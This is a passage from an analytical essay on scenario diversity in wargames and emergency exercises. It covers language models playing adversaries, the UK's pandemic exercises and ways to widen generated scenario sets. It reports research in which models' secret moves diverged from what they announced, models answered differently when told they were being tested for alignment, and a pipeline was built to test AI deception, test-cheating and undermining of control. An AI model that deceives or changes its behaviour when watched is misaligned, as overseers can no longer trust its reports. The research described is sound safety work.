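In this invented case, the model is less consistent than the people, and the effective number of types is the same for both. The model never concedes, withdraws or launches a surprise attack, but only coverage shows this. In twenty games against the human players, there would be a 71% chance of at least one concession.

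Shrivastava and colleagues also found that answers became more alike once the prompt described a specific incident and the other side's reaction. They suggest this happened because fewer responses made sense. If so, a model adversary may become more predictable as injects fill in the details of a crisis.

### Different styles, and moves that no model made

Using several companies' models seems an obvious way to get different opponents, and a recent tournament supports the idea. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

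The three models played differently. Claude usually kept its word when the stakes were low but often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini was erratic, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them to the other models. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games, often by escalating sharply near the end. Some of these differences may come from the roles, since the game described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed to GPT-5.2's change in play.

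Despite these differences, the models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 actions on the menu were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. If the decisions were independent, this would put the true rate of concessions below about 0.5%. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices. A team that trained only against these three models would get plenty of practice responding to threats but none responding to concessions.

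Payne had no human players for comparison, and people playing to win might not have conceded much either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using four training simulations from university courses. Groups of students had represented governments, companies or aid organisations in crises involving Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Six models then received the same background material and menus of economic, security and political actions.

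In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16% to 33%. Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall to models updating their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. But it may have a simpler explanation. The published prompt asks for both rounds in a single reply, so the models apparently chose their second-round actions without learning the results of the first, which the students had discussed. It is also unclear how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first.

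The models' choices were only slightly closer to each other than to the students'. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the six models scored 0.41, and including the students lowered the score to 0.39. The models' reasons were more uniform. For every model, "strategic stability and de-escalation" was the most common main argument, at 34% to 38%, and Solopova and colleagues saw little adversarial reasoning. However, their stability category includes deterrence and the balance of power, so some adversarial reasoning may have been counted there. The prompt also told each model to act as a think-tank analyst and decide for every party in the crisis, which is likely to make rival governments sound alike.

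### An adversary that is too reasonable

In the game most like a real exercise, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. George Mason University's National Security Institute held this test in November 2025, and Wolfe (2026) describes it in *Playing the Adversary*. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a military escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

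The model was a capable opponent in many ways. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. The model also made mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

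The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's play too rational and too predictable. The model raised the pressure step by step, often regardless of what NATO did, and never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move. The experts said real Russian behaviour swings between restraint and sudden escalation. A NATO team that practised only against this model might learn to handle steady pressure but be unprepared for sudden escalation.

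Wolfe traces much of the problem to the instructions, which penalised escalation, gave weights to Russian institutions and included little about Vladimir Putin's personality or tolerance for risk. NATO's actions could change the weights, but only in steps such as 0.1, which were too small to produce a different kind of behaviour. The model's tendency to give measured, consensus-style answers may also have contributed. The institute ran only one game and had no human team play Russia under the same instructions, so it couldn't separate these causes or measure how much the model's play would vary between games.

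### How the instructions set the range

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, while the model playing Russia never threatened to, so neither "too aggressive" nor "too cautious" describes models in general. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that the goal given to a player made a large difference. Models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

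The researchers ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that models instead learned to escalate from their training texts. But if goals matter this much, a planner can get different adversaries from one model by changing its goal. This may work better than assigning personalities, which had no effect in the 2024 game.

A small change in the prompt can also narrow the range of answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war in 32 situations, which varied in factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3 and the standard deviation from 20.3 to 9.2, so the answers clustered near the bottom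 of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06, which means its scores were at or near zero in almost every situation.

Few planners would include that sentence, and a single number is very different from a played-out crisis. But an organisation's standard prompt might contain other language about safety or testing. A planner could check for a similar effect by running the same game with and without that language.

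### Whether thousands of games would help

Supporters of model-run games point out that human games are scarce. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargame designer writes that a human game usually gets one or two runs with one group of players, while models can play a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and enemy moves. The think tank CSIS argues in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* that AI can lower costs and allow more rigorous analysis. Models can also help run games without playing in them. A few seminars at the US Army War College used them to speed up adjudication, which means deciding what each move leads to, according to the college's publication War Room (2026).

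The Turn Zero article predicts that these runs will reveal the full range of outcomes before people play. They would reveal only the outcomes that the model produces. As with written scenarios, more runs can turn up rare moves, but no number of runs will include a concession if the model never concedes. Changing the starting conditions is useful because it presents more situations, but the player is still the same model.

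Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to the idea of learning about human conflict from games among models. They call it a "category error", because a wargame exists to study how people judge and decide under pressure. Often the important finding is why a team ignored a warning or talked itself into an attack, which players can explain afterwards. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players have grudges and favourites and forget things, as real leaders do. Cohen doubts that models will ever play as professionals do.

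The objection is strong when every player is a model and the aim is to predict what people would do. It is weaker for a game like the NATO one, in which people still made one side's decisions and the model only had to give them something realistic to respond to. League and Dawson also expect AI systems to inform real security decisions. If so, games should include these systems, and their behaviour becomes part of what needs studying. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts wargames as a way to test such systems but argues that no game using language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Matlin lists "role collapse" and "failure of strategic imagination" among the possible failures, but the paper is an argument and does not measure how often they happen.

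Panda and Reddie would rather have models write scenarios and injects, help people think through an adversary's options, and analyse notes after the game. This keeps people as the players but brings back the risk that the scenarios will be too alike. A planner could also help the person playing the adversary by running a few hundred games with models as players, listing what the models did, and asking that person to try something that isn't on the list.

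## Human planners, alone and with a model

The alternatives to model-written scenarios, such as last year's scenario, a ready-made package or a committee's own ideas, can also be narrow. Governments were repeating scenarios long before planners had language models, and the UK's record is unusually well documented.

### Britain's outbreak exercises

The UK rehearsed for outbreaks many times before Covid-19, but Hallett (2024), who chairs the country's official Covid-19 inquiry, writes in *Module 1 report* that it "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 each had two scenarios for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that would make half the population ill and kill at least 750,000 people. The other was a new disease other than influenza that would kill at most 1,000 people, so neither scenario covered a pandemic of such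 a disease.

The exercises had the same gap. Eight of those that Hallett describes can be sorted by disease and size:

| | Smaller outbreak | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | none | Silver Swan, Cygnus |
| SARS, MERS or Ebola | Shipshape, Goliath, Bennachie, Alice, Iris, a 2015 Ebola exercise | none |

These eight exercises aren't the full record, but they show how a set can look varied and still have a serious gap. Three drew on SARS, two on MERS, two on influenza and one on Ebola, so by disease the set has 3.7 effective types out of a possible 4. The five SARS and MERS exercises involved coronaviruses, the family that includes the Covid-19 virus. A planner who checked the set against a list of diseases would have missed the gap, which appears only when disease and size are considered together.

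As a result, no exercise in any of the four nations had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in 2016 with more than 950 participants, began in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic, too late for the players to practise stopping the early spread.

### Influenza again, and the "day after"

After Covid-19, the World Health Organization (WHO) began encouraging countries to plan for groups of pathogens that spread in the same way, but its tabletop package for respiratory diseases opens with a novel influenza virus. Countries can adapt the scenario. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (Chugh, Akande and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first four to use it all kept influenza. The Cook Islands imagined a cat influenza and Mongolia an avian influenza at a lake near its capital, while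 Costa Rica and Lebanon used an unspecified new strain.

WHO reasons that different respiratory pathogens call for similar actions, and the results partly support this. All four exercises exposed confusion about who would lead or do what, which would hamper the response to a coronavirus just as much. Mongolia's participants proposed widening the national plan from influenza to respiratory pathogens in general. The choice of virus still matters for some decisions, such as whether to check travellers for fever, which works much less well if people are infectious before they feel ill.

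AI companies may be repeating an old scenario as well. Axios reported in October 2026 that they were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, calls this a replay of a script that US cyber policy has used for thirty years. For example, in a scenario from a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson argues that companies use such stories to influence Congress. If so, they have a reason to choose a plot that legislators already recognise, whether or not it fills a gap in the companies' preparations.

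Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile. The criticism is based on a list of similar titles and themes, not on a measure of how much the scenarios overlap. A catastrophe that has appeared in exercises for thirty years without happening can still be a real risk.

### Why planners repeat themselves

One good reason to repeat exercises is that likely hazards deserve more practice. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year. Repeating an exercise also helps train replacements for staff who have left. If a fifth of staff leave each year, only about half of those who took part in an exercise are still there three years later.

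This defence justifies only limited repetition. Suppose an influenza pandemic is five times as likely as a pandemic of another kind and would do the same harm, and that each further exercise on the same hazard is worth half as much as the last. If the first exercise on the other pandemic is worth 1, successive influenza exercises are worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63. A planner should then run three influenza exercises and devote the fourth to the other pandemic. These figures are invented, and real likelihoods are uncertain. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government in 2021 not to let likelihood be the main guide to priorities, because it is often hard to assess with confidence.

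Limited resources were another reason for the UK's narrow planning. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil contingencies office, told the inquiry that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than the office had. A language model could greatly reduce the work of writing scenarios, but it would help less with analysing each one, gathering hundreds of officials to play it and acting on what they find.

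### What a wider set would have changed

The strongest evidence that the UK's narrow scenarios did harm comes from testing and contact tracing. The influenza scenario treated mass infection as inevitable, so it gave planners no reason to prepare for large-scale tracing. The 2019 scenario for other new diseases assumed basic tracing would control the outbreak. The UK therefore had a system for small numbers of cases and had to build a much larger one during the pandemic. A single exercise on a large coronavirus outbreak would probably have exposed the problem.

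But even here, the scenarios were only partly to blame. Participants in an exercise about a much smaller outbreak than Covid-19 had raised several of the right questions, and the health department didn't follow them up. Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, used a hypothetical MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing.

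Other failures had little to do with the choice of scenario. The report on Cygnus concluded that the UK could not cope even with a severe influenza pandemic, the hazard it had practised. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. The board in charge of that work had not met for a year, while the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the EU. The health service ran close to capacity in normal times, and officials had known for years that social care would struggle in an emergency. More varied exercises would not have provided more beds, and the government might have left their lessons unfinished too.

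The UK case therefore partly supports the claim that narrower exercises leave an organisation less prepared, but it can't show how large the effect is, because no similar country ran a wider set of exercises for comparison. South Korea and Taiwan expanded testing quickly in 2020, but they had learned from serious outbreaks of MERS and SARS, not from more imaginative exercises. Preparation for one emergency can also help with another. Oliver Dowden, then a minister, told the inquiry that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the government "match fit" for Covid-19, partly because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. Ministers have an interest in saying so, but extra staff are useful in most emergencies.

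### Better ideas that are more alike

When people write with a language model's help, their individual work often improves, but their pieces become more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser (2024) showed this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, a study in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups: 95 wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five.

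Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written alone. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and for publication. The least creative writers gained most. But stories in both groups with access to the model were closer to their group's average. The difference was less than one point on a 100-point similarity scale, though scores for the stories written alone spanned only about eight points. The assisted stories also resembled the model's suggestions more, so the writers had probably anchored on them.

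The effect can be much larger. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT and each submitted one idea. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, compared with none of the ideas from people working without it, according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the team's research centre, the Mack Institute. Nine ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

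The toy was an extreme case, but the drop in variety was statistically significant in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* notes that participants often typed similar prompts, which may explain some of the drop.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that working with a model reduced variety by an average of 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but the estimate comes from only six results with 1,017 participants, and its confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

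If exercise design follows the same pattern, each hospital would see its scenario improve and have good reason to keep using the model, even as scenarios became more alike across hospitals.

### Who supplies the idea

The narrowing depends on what people leave to the model. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors in three ways. Some worked alone, some received metaphors and explanations from a model, and some thought of a metaphor first and used the model only to help explain it. The figures are the average similarity between each metaphor and the rest of its group, so a lower number means more variety:

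| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Model helps explain the writer's metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Model suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Metaphors that people thought of themselves kept nearly all their variety. When the model suggested metaphors, they became more alike, and the non-native speakers' advantage was no longer statistically detectable. But when Dong and Yakura compared metaphors and explanations together, responses from the group that used the model only for explanations were also more similar, because the model made the wording more uniform even though the ideas stayed varied.

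A planner who chooses twelve incidents and then asks a model to write the injects would probably keep most of the list's variety, although this experiment tested metaphors, not scenarios.

Dong and Yakura also gave three models each participant's background, such as age, education and first language, and had them write as that person. Every simulated group's writing was less varied than every human group's, including that of the people who had received the model's suggestions. The best model reached about 75% of the variety of people working alone. A planner who asks a model to imagine a committee with a nurse, an engineer and a police officer may get less variety than from three real people in those jobs.

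Other experiments suggest that the form of help matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less varied when the model led the work or made suggestions, but not in a question-based mode. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes a field experiment with 758 management consultants in which those who handed more work to AI and edited less produced more generic results. The consultants chose how much to hand over, so the less careful ones may have delegated more. The same paper notes that most of the evidence comes from short, single sessions. Exercise planners may work on a scenario for months, which gives them more time to change what a model suggests, or to get used to accepting it.

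### When a model adds variety

In at least one large experiment, AI ideas made people's answers more varied, though no more creative on average. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) showed people example ideas, then asked them for unusual uses of everyday objects. People's answers had been converging on the examples they saw, and showing many AI examples partly interrupted this.

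This may be closer to emergency planning than the story experiment is. Planners already see one another's scenarios through templates, conferences and official packages. A model could help a planner who has run the same ransomware exercise for five years, even if the model's own range is limited. But as more planners consult the same model, its suggestions would join the scenarios they already share and add less variety.

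The effect can also differ between features of the same text. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions. The variance in how the essays held together fell by 70% to 78%, while the range of viewpoints grew. Depth of argument also became more varied when the instructions were specific. The students took no part in the rewriting, so the experiment shows how a model changes finished drafts, not how people write with a model. It does suggest that a planner could ask a model to improve a scenario's timeline without also asking it to reconsider the threat.

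### A crowd is not a planner

The human groups in these experiments had a large advantage in variety over a typical exercise planner, because many people contributed to each pool. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, a different person wrote each of the 95 stories produced without a model, whereas one emergency manager may write all twelve of a hospital's scenarios.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from students on a design course with ideas from models working alone. Both proposed new products that would sell for under $50. The students' ideas were more varied, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.773, compared with 0.585 for GPT-4 from March 2023 and 0.756 for the best single model, a 2024 version of GPT-4. One model can therefore come close to the variety of a whole class, and its ideas might well be more varied than those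 of any single student who had to produce a hundred. The paper cites earlier research in which people's ideas became less novel as they practised a creative task.

The students' ideas in this study covered a wider range than the model's, but the further a student's idea was from the nearest model idea, the less interested customers were in buying it. Similarly, a scenario might be unusual because it is implausible. But planners shouldn't judge scenarios as customers judge products, since an incident that nobody wants to think about may be the one the staff need to practise.

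The story and brainstorming experiments are therefore mainly evidence about how similar scenarios are across organisations. A single planner's scenarios may not become narrower with a model if that planner would have reused a template anyway.

### Managers who imagine the future

Foresight exercises, in which an organisation imagines several possible futures to test its plans, are a closer parallel than stories or toys. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, studied how innovation managers used ChatGPT to write scenarios. Some delegated the whole task, some sought confirmation of their existing beliefs, and some used it to find information but did the thinking themselves. Zoccarato and colleagues report that the approach affected how deep and diverse the results were, and whether ChatGPT challenged or reinforced the managers' assumptions.

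A manager who delegates all scenario writing to a model gets the scenarios it tends to produce, while one who uses it to confirm their own choices keeps the scenarios they already favoured, now with a fluent argument for them. A programme could therefore stay narrow after adopting a model without the model being the cause.

Queensland University of Technology's *Outsmarting uncertainty* reports that language models cut staff hours by 60% to 70% and the cost of producing scenarios by about 60% in a government pilot. It also credits the pilot with "greater diversity and depth", because the team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. But eight scenarios are not necessarily more diverse than four, since they could describe the same four futures twice. The time saved could still be valuable if staff used some of it to look for futures the set had missed.

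In a Swedish workshop, managers chose the contents of each scenario before a model wrote it. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues gave ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company a table of seven themes about recycling, with two or three possible developments for each. Two groups each picked one development per theme, and a facilitator had ChatGPT turn the choices into a story. The table allowed 288 combinations, so the managers had many different scenarios to choose from.

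The two groups nevertheless made the same choice on four of the seven themes. In both futures, reuse increased, most materials were recycled and digital tracking worked for most products. Random choices would have matched on about three themes, so two groups are too few to show that the managers' choices were narrow. The model couldn't have caused this overlap, because the managers made their choices before it wrote anything. No group wrote scenarios without ChatGPT, so the workshop can't show what the model added or removed.

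### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have compared exercise designers who use a language model with designers who don't. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists model-written scenarios and injects as future work. The nearest experiment, *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025), had design experts and laypeople write scenarios with or without an AI writing assistant. Those scenarios described how someone would use software, and the study compared their quality but not their variety.

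In a useful trial, each designer would write a whole set of scenarios. If each wrote only one, the group without a model would again benefit from pooling many people's ideas, and the result would have little bearing on a hospital where one person plans every drill.

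## Ways to widen a generated set of scenarios

Planners can change how they ask a language model for scenarios, decide the plots themselves, or have another program check for repeats. Raising the temperature or telling the model to write something different added little variety to stories, but some other methods work better. Methods that leave fewer choices to the model take more of the planner's time, but they leave the planner knowing more about what the set contains. No published study appears to have tried any of these methods in a real exercise programme, so most of the evidence comes from creative writing, teaching materials and safety tests for AI agents.

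### Asking for several scenarios at once

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it, reason that a model asked for one joke gives its likeliest joke. A model asked for five jokes with probabilities gives its likeliest set of five, and a likely set contains some variety. They collected 30 answers for each prompt, usually five per request, and compared several ways of asking. These scores are mean pairwise distances, multiplied by 100 and averaged across models from 2025 or earlier:

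| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Tell another", with earlier answers in view | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning step by step | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking the model for a plain list achieved 59% to 89% of the diversity gain from asking for five answers with probabilities. But human raters saw less benefit from lists of stories, which are the closest of the three tasks to exercise scenarios. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.76 when it wrote a list and 3.06 when it added probabilities. A list's higher embedding score may therefore partly reflect new wording.

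Asking for more answers per request can also widen the set. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or every valid answer in a single reply, and asking for every valid answer gave the most varied set. But Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they requested too many answers at once, so several short lists may be safer than one long one.

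A planner shouldn't read the probability a model gives a scenario as the chance that the incident will happen. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked to name a US state gave California a probability of 0.25 and South Dakota 0.11. The probabilities can still be used to control variety. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked only for answers below a set probability, its answers became more varied as that limit was lowered.

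Zhang and colleagues also provide rare evidence that practising on a more varied set helps, although they tested this on small models rather than people. They had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 maths questions with each kind of request, then trained the models on them. One model scored 27.2% on standard maths tests without the extra training. It scored 26.1% after training on questions written one at a time, 30.5% after training on questions written in lists, and 32.7% after training on questions written with verbalized sampling. The questions may have differed in quality as well as variety.

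*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a red-teaming study, used verbalized sampling over several turns to help generate starting ideas for tests of AI agents that operate computers. Without it, the ideas shared more word sequences, and their overlap score was 0.14 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison removed both the probabilities and the conversation containing earlier ideas, so it can't show which helped.

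The clearest warning about narrowing comes from teaching materials. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems and essay feedback from six models with work by curriculum writers and teachers. The researchers labelled each item by what the student had to do, as a planner might label scenarios by what staff have to do. Requests for mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'.

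Tan and colleagues then tried verbalized sampling and a prompt for 20 answers with "diverse instructional values". Both made the text more varied without widening the range of tasks, and could concentrate the output further on tasks that were already too common. A planner who tries a new prompt should therefore count the different threats and staff decisions in the set before and after.

Verbalized sampling might also make the adversary in a crisis game less predictable. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked to donate to charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the software picked one. The simulated donations were closer to real people's than those from ordinary prompting, and some simulated donors resisted or changed their minds. A simulated military adversary could work the same way, but it could make a concession only if the model listed one.

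### Roles, topics and other models

The evidence so far suggests that giving a model a persona, such as a night nurse or a disgruntled engineer, may do little to vary its scenarios. Assigned personalities made no significant difference in Lamparth and colleagues' crisis game, and the simulated participants in Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment were less varied than the people they imitated.

Assigning a topic looks more promising. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the variety of comments under nearly 7,500 YouTube videos. They compared one model with several, and gave some models an "aspect" to write about, such as a technical comparison or a joke for fans. Several models with different aspects came closest to the human comments, which were still more varied.

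In the main experiment, the aspects came from the human comments. A program sorted each video's comments into groups, typically eight or nine, and wrote a description of each group for the models to follow, so people had already supplied much of the variety. A hospital could do the equivalent by taking hazards from its risk register and requesting one scenario about each. That should widen the set more than asking for a nurse's scenario and then an engineer's, because both scenarios might be about ransomware.

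Adding more models helps less each time. If $K$ models each write an equal share of a large set, the mean pairwise distance is

$$\bar d_K = \frac{1}{K}\,d_{\text{same}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\,d_{\text{different}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between two answers from one model and $d_{\text{different}}$ the average between answers from two models. Suppose these are 0.15 and 0.24, roughly in line with the similarities in *Artificial Hivemind*. Two models then give a mean of 0.195 and five give 0.222, and no number of models can exceed 0.24. In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of the same kind of data, answers that expressed different ideas were typically 0.28 to 0.30 apart. Even a very large collection of models would therefore fall short of a set in which every answer had its own idea. If newer models are more alike, as Patel and colleagues found, the limit is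 lower still.

A mixture can also be less varied than its best member. Tripto and colleagues prove that mixing improves on the average of the models involved, provided that models differ more from each other than from themselves, but a repetitive model can still dilute a varied one. Liu and colleagues saw both outcomes when they collected 50 answers per question from 18 openly available models. Their score adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides it by the highest possible total:

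| Who writes the 50 answers | Real users' questions | Curated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| Best two models, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| Best model for each question, chosen with hindsight | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight helped much more than splitting the work between the best two, but a program trained to predict the best model reached only 26.3% on users' questions. A planner with a single brief doesn't need such a program. They can send the brief to three or four models, count the distinct and usable incidents in each list, and merge the lists if they differ.

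A planner with only one model could have it reason in several languages. According to *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), this gave more varied answers than reasoning only in English, and the answers were often as varied as those from the best single language. Nobody seems to have checked whether using several languages also changes the threats in a scenario.

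### Crossing the dimensions of a crisis

The planner can also choose the plots and leave only the writing to the model. The planner first lists the dimensions of a crisis, such as the hazard, the place, the timing, what else has failed and who is absent, and several possible values for each. The planner then generates every combination of values, removes the impossible ones and picks a few that differ widely from one another.

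Suppose a hospital uses three dimensions with three values each:

| Hazard | Month | What else has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | January | Phones |
| Bus crash | April | Blood deliveries |
| Heatwave | July | Backup generator |

These give 27 combinations. If the hospital's region has heatwaves only in summer, the planner strikes out the six combinations with a heatwave in January or April, leaving 21.

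The distance between two scenarios can be the number of columns in which they differ, from 0 to 3. With four scenarios and only three values per column, at least two scenarios must share a value in each column. The six pairs can therefore differ in at most $6 \times 3 - 3 = 15$ places, an average of 2.5. This set reaches that limit:

| Scenario | Hazard | Month | What else has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
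| A | Ransomware | January | Phones |
| B | Bus crash | April | Blood deliveries |
| C | Heatwave | July | Backup generator |
| D | Bus crash | January | Backup generator |

Every value appears at least once, and no two scenarios share more than one value. Four scenarios drawn at random from the 21 would have an average distance of about 2.0 and leave out the heatwave 51% of the time. A computer can quickly check all 5,985 possible sets of four and would find 450 tied for first place, so the planner can still choose among them by judgement. This set pairs the heatwave with a failed generator, and a bus crash with a blood shortage, because each failure makes that hazard much harder to handle.

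The four scenarios contain only 12 of the 25 possible pairs of values, so staff would never practise a ransomware attack during a blood shortage. The simple distance also gives a change of month the same weight as a change of hazard, which is rarely right. A planner can fix this by counting the hazard column two or three times.

The method also depends on which combinations the planner removes. A planner who removes unlikely combinations as well as impossible ones will recreate the narrowness that the table was meant to prevent. Crossing disease with size would have shown that the UK had no exercise on a large coronavirus outbreak, but only if planners had kept that combination. Like the catalogues used for cyber exercises, a table also can't produce a hazard that nobody entered. A language model can suggest extra values, which is safer than having it choose the final four.

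Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, ran an early test of whether a chatbot could judge how far apart scenarios are. The test used five storylines that climate researchers use to describe how society might develop by 2100. The distances between them ranged from 2.2 to 5.6 under a numerical method called Scenario Diversity Analysis. Carlsen asked ChatGPT-3.5 to compare the texts, and it paired storyline 2 with 4 and 1 with 5, and described 3 as the most dissimilar. Storylines 2 and 4 were also the closest pair by the numerical method, and Carlsen considered the overall result relatively good for less than 15 minutes' work.

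The chatbot's grouping would have been a misleading guide for choosing a subset. By Carlsen's figures, the three storylines furthest apart are 1, 3 and 5, with an average distance of 5.0. Taking one storyline from each of the chatbot's groups would have meant dropping 1 or 5, which lowers the average to between 4.4 and 4.7. This was one informal test of a model that is now very old, and it had probably seen the storylines in training because they were well known. The test also involved comparing scenarios, which may be easier than inventing them.

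Crossing guarantees that every listed value appears in at least one scenario, which no prompt can do. No published trial appears to show whether exercises chosen this way expose more weaknesses than those a planner would usually choose.

### Generators with critics

Developers who need hundreds of scenarios often have one model write them and another reject the poor or repetitive ones. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Amazon to test whether AI models deceive people, cheat on tests or undermine human control. They divided these behaviours into seven categories and 20 subcategories, matched the categories with suitable kinds of scenario, and wrote two or three examples for each match.

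Kumarage and colleagues don't show the generator the scenarios it has already written, because they expect it would produce minor variations on them. A critic with access to all the accepted scenarios checks each draft for repetition, realism and other qualities. It rejects drafts whose embeddings are too close to an accepted scenario's, and it looks for overused plots, such as a supervisor who orders the model to do something unethical. After a rejection, another model revises the draft using the critic's comments.

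It is debatable whether to hide earlier scenarios from the generator. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, answers were more varied when the model could see its earlier ones than when it wrote each from scratch. Hiding them can also waste many drafts. If 2% of drafts are about insiders, the generator will write 50 on average to produce one for the critic. Revision helps because the critic can suggest unused settings, but moving a scenario from a bank to a laboratory doesn't change its plot.

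A new scenario passes the critic's similarity check if its embedding isn't too close to any other in the same combination of risk and scenario type, so the same plot could still appear once in each combination. The search for overused plots helps, but it relies on keywords and finds only patterns that someone has thought to include.

The finished set has 1,052 scenarios. Two human experts rated 70 of them and gave average scores of 2.34 to 2.54 out of 3 for relevance, realism and effectiveness. Three language models, including the main generator, gave higher scores of 2.70 to 2.92. None of these ratings measured variety.

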